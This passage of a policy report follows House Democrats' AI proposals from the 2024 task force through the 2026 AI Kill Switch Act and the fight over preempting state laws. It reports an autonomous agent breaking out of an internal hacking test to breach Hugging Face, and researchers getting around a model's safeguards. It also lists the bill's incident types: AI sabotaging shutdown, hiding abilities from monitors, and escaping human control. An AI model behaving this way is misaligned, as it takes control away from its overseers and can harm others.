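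That second worry was political as well as technical. After the hearing she told reporters she was "absolutely concerned" about facial recognition becoming a form of social control, according to BuzzFeed News' *AOC*. IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules* reported that she was also intent on legislation.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced her House bill on sexual deepfakes, the DEFIANCE Act, *H.R. 7569* (2024), on 6 March 2024, about two weeks after joining the task force, so it was not part of the record on which Jeffries appointed her. Lieu and four Republicans were among the cosponsors. The bill would let victims of non-consensual, sexually explicit forgeries sue the people who produced, distributed or received them, according to her office's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024). She was still campaigning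 for its passage in January 2026, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026).

### Work, schools and research: Bonamici, Stevens and Foushee

The three Science Committee Democrats set out their priorities in a joint release from Valerie Foushee's office on 21 February 2024, the day after their appointment. None of them proposed a specific law in it.

Bonamici, who also sat on the Education and the Workforce Committee, gave the broadest list of concerns. She named deepfake robocalls, algorithmic bias and threats to data privacy as reasons for guardrails, and also raised AI's effects on jobs and energy use. The kind of rule Clarke favoured is hard to apply to jobs and energy. An employer can test whether hiring software treats applicants equally, but that test won't show how many jobs the software will eliminate or how much electricity it needs.

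Foushee spoke as the representative of a North Carolina district with universities, community colleges and what she called one of the country's largest research hubs. She praised local scientists' work on "trustworthy AI applications" and wanted regulation based on "practical and ethical considerations". Her list of risks was similar to Clarke's, with equity and bias first, then privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation.

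Stevens was the most enthusiastic of the three. She said Michigan, the centre of the US car industry, had "so much to gain" from AI, citing self-driving vehicles and scientific discovery. She also promised to minimise the downsides but did not name any.

### Fraud, health and defence: Pettersen, Bera and Jacobs

Pettersen's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*, H.R. 5808, proposed less than its title suggests. She introduced it on 28 September 2023 with Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican. According to its findings, many banks let customers identify themselves by voice, and criminals can copy a voice from recordings on social media.

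The bill would have set up a task force of seven financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to study the problem, with the Treasury secretary as chair. The task force would have asked for public comments within 90 days. Within a year, it would have given Congress standard definitions, a list of best practices for banks and recommendations for laws. The bill would not have required banks to change how they checked customers' identities, so it offered little protection by itself but was easy for both parties to support, much like Lieu's commission.

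Bera, a doctor who had taught at the University of California, Davis, medical school, emphasised AI's benefits. He wrote to TIME in February 2024 that AI could make patient care more efficient, improve results and cut costs "if used responsibly", but he did not say what responsible use would require. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat and cosponsor of the Senate's Algorithmic Accountability Act, pointed to one possible requirement when he cited hospital systems that underestimated the needs of Black patients. A hospital could save money with such a system and still give some patients worse care, so Bera's goals would need something like the comparison by group in Clarke's bill.

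Jacobs had already won approval for a military AI proposal in June 2023, when the House Armed Services Committee adopted her amendment to the annual defence bill (DefenseScoop, *House lawmakers want DOD to create a process for reporting and retiring*, 2023). It would have required the Pentagon to write clear criteria for whether an AI system was "functioning responsibly", then identify systems that failed and correct or retire them. Service members would have had a formal way to report errors and biases, even in combat. The Pentagon would have had to start within 120 days of the law's passage and report to Congress on the effects, but it would still have judged its own systems.

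When she was appointed, Jacobs named bias and discrimination as the outcomes to prevent. She was also the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for Africa. In her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she called for the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries, to have a voice in international AI rules.

### Beyer and Jacobs on extinction

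The twelve disagreed most clearly about existential risk. Beyer told TIME that the task force should spend some of its time on it because serious people, such as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, feared the end of humanity. He argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance deserved attention, since events that unlikely do happen, as hurricanes and storms show. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican on the task force, also wanted it to consider the risk.

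Jacobs thought getting the rules right "on the little things" would also protect against the big risk. She added that the heavy focus on extinction was making people miss harms that AI was already causing.

Beyer's conclusion is stronger than his comparison with hurricanes. With about eight billion people alive, multiplying the loss by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction gives eight million expected deaths, which is enough to justify some of a task force's time. But forecasters can estimate the odds of a severe hurricane from records covering many years and coastlines, and extinction has no such record. Beyer offered his figure as an illustration, and the comparison doesn't show whether the real one is higher or far lower. The lack of a record also helps his case in one way, because nobody could learn from a first disaster and do better next time. The argument doesn't settle which policy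 to adopt. To justify one, Beyer would need to show that it reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

Jacobs's claim that small rules guard against the large risk is partly right. Regulators with technical staff, channels for reporting failures and the power to withdraw a faulty system would help against both kinds of harm, and her defence amendment included two of the three. But Clarke's Act would have applied when a company used AI in decisions about consumers, so it would have missed a dangerous model that a developer was still testing in its laboratory. A test for racial bias in lending won't detect whether a model can help design a pathogen, which was Eshoo's worry. And if a system can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, as Foster feared, finding faults and correcting them later may not be enough.

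Her claim about attention is harder to assess. It may have been true of public debate in early 2024, but it does not describe her colleagues' bills well, since most dealt with bias, fraud, fakes, transparency or research. Extinction did not dominate the task force's eventual report either. In *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger rules on advanced AI, counted one use of "catastrophic" in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. A word count is a crude measure, but the center also objected that the report did not discuss AI agents escaping human control. In Congress, at least, extreme risks were more likely to be neglected than other risks.

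The two members differed less in practice. Jacobs also supported a safeguard against catastrophe. She welcomed the report's support for human control over nuclear launches and said it complemented language she had championed in that year's defence bill, according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Secures Key Wins in Bipartisan AI Task Force Report* (2024). In July 2026 she and Beyer joined Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, in introducing a bill to require human oversight when the military intentionally uses autonomous or AI-enabled weapons to kill. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Someone worried about mistaken killings today and someone worried about losing control of AI later could both support that bill, but they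 would still have reason to disagree over a rule aimed only at future systems, or over how a small agency should divide its staff.

### China and limits on use

Stevens emphasized competition with China more than the others did. She told TIME that the United States and its Western allies, not the Chinese Communist Party, should be "setting the rules for the road".

Clarke and Ocasio-Cortez focused first on the people AI systems judge or watch. For them, a rule that slowed the use of a system might be working as intended, since some uses should wait until a company has tested them and others perhaps should not happen at all. If Stevens's main aim was to stay ahead, the same delay was a drawback. Clarke's requirement to report to the FTC before deployment shows how the two aims could conflict.

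At the 2019 facial recognition hearing, the law professor Andrew Ferguson described a Chinese surveillance state that used cameras and AI to monitor religious minorities and dissent. He warned that the same technology could appear on the streets of Washington the next day, because no law prevented it. His testimony could give Stevens a reason to want democracies to lead and Ocasio-Cortez a reason to restrict the technology at home, regardless of who leads.

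The conflict between Stevens and Clarke is real but easy to exaggerate. Stevens wanted America to write the rules, and a country with no rules of its own has little to offer others as a model. Clarke's Act did not ban any category of AI. The two would probably have differed most over how much delay and paperwork a company should accept before using a new system, but neither had given a figure for that.

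### A shared fear of election deepfakes

All eight task force members who spoke to TIME, from both parties, feared that deepfakes could affect elections. No other subject was unanimous. Several members raised bias, privacy, healthcare and AI's effects on workers, and several mentioned the CREATE AI Act, Eshoo's bill for public research computing. The interviews took place weeks after the fake Biden robocall, which may explain some of the agreement.

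The members who feared AI fakes did not agree on a remedy. Clarke wanted to require labels, with prison for the worst violations. Pettersen wanted regulators to study the problem of fakes in banking first. Labels on political ads also had a weakness, because anonymous or foreign forgers might not comply. Clarke accepted that disclaimers were only the easiest step before the 2024 election, and told City & State that social media platforms also had a responsibility to act against content meant to disrupt voting.

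TIME quoted only six of the twelve Democrats: Beyer, Foster, Jacobs, Stevens, Bera and Pettersen. Its interviews can't establish what all of Jeffries's appointees thought, although Clarke's bills and Bonamici's mention of robocalls fit what those six said. The members' bills are also limited evidence, because a bill shows what a member chose to spend time on, often because of a committee seat, and doesn't prove opposition to anything else. No other task force Democrat backed Pettersen's bill on bank scams, the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*, in 2023, but Bonamici and Ocasio-Cortez were among the original cosponsors when she reintroduced it in 2025.

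## What became of their views in the 2024 report and in the disputes of 2025 and 2026?

The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. Most of the causes the Democratic members had brought to the group appear in it, though usually as something for Congress to study, support or monitor. Within two years, some of the same members wanted much firmer rules, including federal power to shut down an AI system.

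### The report of December 2024

The report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to Iyer and Hendrix in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). They gave its length as 253 pages, but Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi gave it as 273 in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (2025). The chapters cover subjects such as healthcare, finance and national security, so nearly every appointee could find a familiar topic.

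| Subject | Democrats who had worked on it or raised it | What the task force found or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | Clarke, Ocasio-Cortez | Human checks on highly consequential decisions; more expertise for existing regulators |
| Deepfakes | Clarke, Bonamici, Pettersen | No single technical method can authenticate all content |
| Research | Eshoo, Beyer, Foushee | Continued federal support for AI research |
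| Work and education | Bonamici, Stevens | AI training and literacy; attention to how labour law protects workers |
| Finance | Foster, Pettersen | More AI expertise for financial regulators; rules that small firms can manage |
| Health | Bera | Safe, transparent and effective AI; standards for legal liability |
| Defence | Jacobs | Congressional oversight of policy on autonomous weapons |
| Openly released models | Eshoo | Limited evidence for restricting them; continued monitoring of the risks |

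The report's wording was softer than that of the members' own bills. The task force shared Clarke's concern about discrimination but did not endorse the testing requirement in her Algorithmic Accountability Act. It was even further from Eshoo's earlier position. She had urged action against Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the task force she now belonged to saw little evidence for restricting open models at all.

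The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee leading the hearings. Jacobs sat on that committee. But hearings don't limit what a weapon may do, and on this point the report didn't go as far as her 2023 amendment on faulty military AI.

The chapter on preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject, took no side. It said Congress could use preemption in several ways, including to set a floor or a ceiling for state rules, and recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI. Members who later disagreed about state laws could all cite the chapter. The report gave even less attention to existential risk, although Beyer had wanted the task force to spend some of its time on the subject. The Center for AI Policy complained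 about the lack of attention.

### How the members and others received it

In the statements Jeffries's office published with the report, Jeffries called it "serious, sober and substantive" and hoped it would guide legislation. He repeated that guardrails were needed to stop bad actors. Johnson did not mention guardrails, so the small difference between the two leaders at the launch remained after ten months of joint work.

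Lieu said that members from a "wide spectrum of political views" had reached a shared vision, but he called the report "only the first step". He also admitted that "we don't know what we don't know", with AI software and hardware changing so fast.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the report's findings closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach", in which existing regulators each handle AI in their own field. Beyer had argued for much the same thing in January 2024, while Lieu had wanted a dedicated AI agency. On this question, the report Lieu put his name to was closer to Beyer's view than to his own.

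Lieu's description of the report as a first step only partly answers the Center for AI Policy's complaint. It explains why the report left gaps, but not why loss of human control was one of them. That worry was not new in December 2024, and Foster had talked publicly about deceptive behaviour in language models soon after his appointment.

In June 2025, Beyer told Nextgov that he still expected Congress to act on the recommendations. By then the parties were fighting over state laws.

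### A commission for Democrats only

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. No Democrat voted for it, but the bill covered so much else that the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

That December, Jeffries set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Its three co-chairs were Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who had not served on the task force, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). The commission would meet throughout 2026 to examine guardrails and AI's effects on the economy, safety and health. MeriTalk reported that all House Democrats could take part and that Jeffries promised key roles to those who had been on the task force.

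The commission was better placed than the task force to turn its ideas into bills, provided that Democrats won the House. It did not need Republican agreement, and it included Lofgren and Pallone, whose committees would handle much of any legislation. In the launch announcement from Lofgren's office, Pallone rejected "blanket moratoriums" on state laws and said that Congress should learn from what state and local governments had done.

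In March 2026 the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of Democrats allied with trade unions, wrote to lobby all five co-chairs about the policy framework they were preparing. Lieu also kept working with Republicans from the old task force. He and one of them, Neal Dunn of Florida, sponsored the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the penalties for financial crimes that use AI, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe.

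### The dispute over state laws

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law.

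The draft would probably have suspended a law California passed in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A state law on how landlords use AI to screen tenants looks safer, since it regulates the landlord's decision and not the making of the model. But the line between developing a model and using one is not always clear. A state might, for example, require any model sold to landlords to pass a bias test first.

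The commission's leaders rejected the draft the same day. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They did not support it "as it currently stands", which left room for a revised version.

Preemption alone does not explain the rejection, because in its main phrase the commission complained about weak federal rules as much as about lost state ones. The two complaints are linked, since a state gives up less when the federal law that replaces its own is strict. Outside opponents did object to the preemption clause, including the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, the American Civil Liberties Union and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Rush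 to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Trahan said the draft would address AI's threats "without smothering American innovation". Lieu agreed with her about the urgency but told reporters that members had to build a consensus first. Lieu, a member of the leadership himself, also said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders or the wider caucus, so the statement is not proof of what Jeffries thought. Obernolte and Trahan had not won over the Republicans either. The majority leader, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill.

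Lieu does not object to preemption as such, but he would reject a federal ceiling. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After President Trump signed an executive order that month to restrict state regulation, Lieu's office objected that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state laws.

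If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave them three, a federal ceiling would let a company wait 15 days everywhere. Under a federal floor, the company would still have to report within three days in that state, and the 15-day limit would apply in states with weaker rules or none. Clarke had chosen a floor for her deepfake bill in 2023.

Lieu's argument to industry fits awkwardly with this position. In November 2026 he asked companies whether they would rather have the federal government or all 50 states regulate them, but under a federal floor both might. Companies that want a single national rule would gain much from his approach only if the federal standard were strict enough that most states chose not to add to it.

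Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that give people more protection than the federal law. She described the result as a "federal floor", which brought her closer to Lieu's position, but Broadband Breakfast noted that no bill text had followed. Lieu was meanwhile drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set a federal floor.

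### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's main AI bill of 2026, H.R. 9917, followed a security breach. In July an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

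The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two main tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

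The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules that require these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Outside testing, four kinds of event would count:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
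- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or can shut it down
- humans lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it could include a customer service agent that invents an unwanted goal and harms nobody.

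After an incident, the department could order a response in proportion to the danger, up to a full shutdown. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

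Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion from it could keep paying for years, although the government could also seek a court order.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could fix part of this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. But the bill does not require updates to the definition of an incident, which contains the exemption for testing. A test arguably ends when an agent breaks out of its controlled environment, but Congress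 would do better to write that into the bill.

The order would also come late, because the department could act only after finding that an incident "has occurred", even though it could require companies to prepare for a credible risk. A shutdown switch is also of limited use for a model that people have already downloaded, the same problem that had weakened Eshoo's plea for export controls.

The government did use export controls on AI models in June 2026, four years after her letter. The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Lieu's bill for closing a gap in the law, by which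 it meant that no law guaranteed that companies could switch their systems off. The government could already make a model unavailable, but only through export controls, which were imprecise and meant for another purpose.

In 2023 Lieu had wanted a commission of experts to spend a year studying AI before Congress wrote comprehensive rules. This bill would instead give an existing department emergency powers. It mostly deals with failures after a model's release, since it would not require a developer to pass a government test before releasing one. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

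### Beyer's letter and the other members

Beyer and Rep. Lori Trahan wrote to House leaders on 16 September 2026 to ask for urgent legislation. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and wanted Congress to act "before true catastrophes occur", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office. Six of the ten signatories had served on the task force: Democrats Beyer, Lieu, Jacobs and Foushee, and Republicans Obernolte and Scott Franklin.

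Jacobs, who had disagreed with Beyer over extinction in 2024, may have signed the letter without changing her mind. It named threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system, which someone focused on present harms could take just as seriously. The letter also avoided the question of preemption, on which Lieu and Obernolte differed, by asking leaders to advance existing bipartisan bills.

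The next day Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (2026) that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. Jeffries called AI safety a serious issue. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that by December there was a new bipartisan caucus on the subject. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted AI safety guardrails.

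Clarke and Ocasio-Cortez did not sign the September letter, but neither did most of their colleagues. Clarke reintroduced her Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2025, and Ocasio-Cortez was still pressing for her DEFIANCE Act in early 2026. Eshoo retired from the House in January 2025, and Stevens entered Michigan's Senate race that spring.

### Lieu and Jeffries after the 2026 election

Democrats won the House in November 2026. On 18 November they elected Lieu caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, unopposed and without a counted vote, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). He will take over in January 2027 as the first Asian American caucus chair, the Daily Bruin reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was in line to become Speaker, whom the full House elects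 when a new Congress meets. As Speaker, he would have the control over floor votes that he lacked in 2024.

Lieu told reporters in June that the commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries "by the end of the year", for use once Democrats were in control. There was no public sign of it in early December, but the deadline had not yet passed, and Lieu had promised to give the framework to Jeffries, not to publish it.
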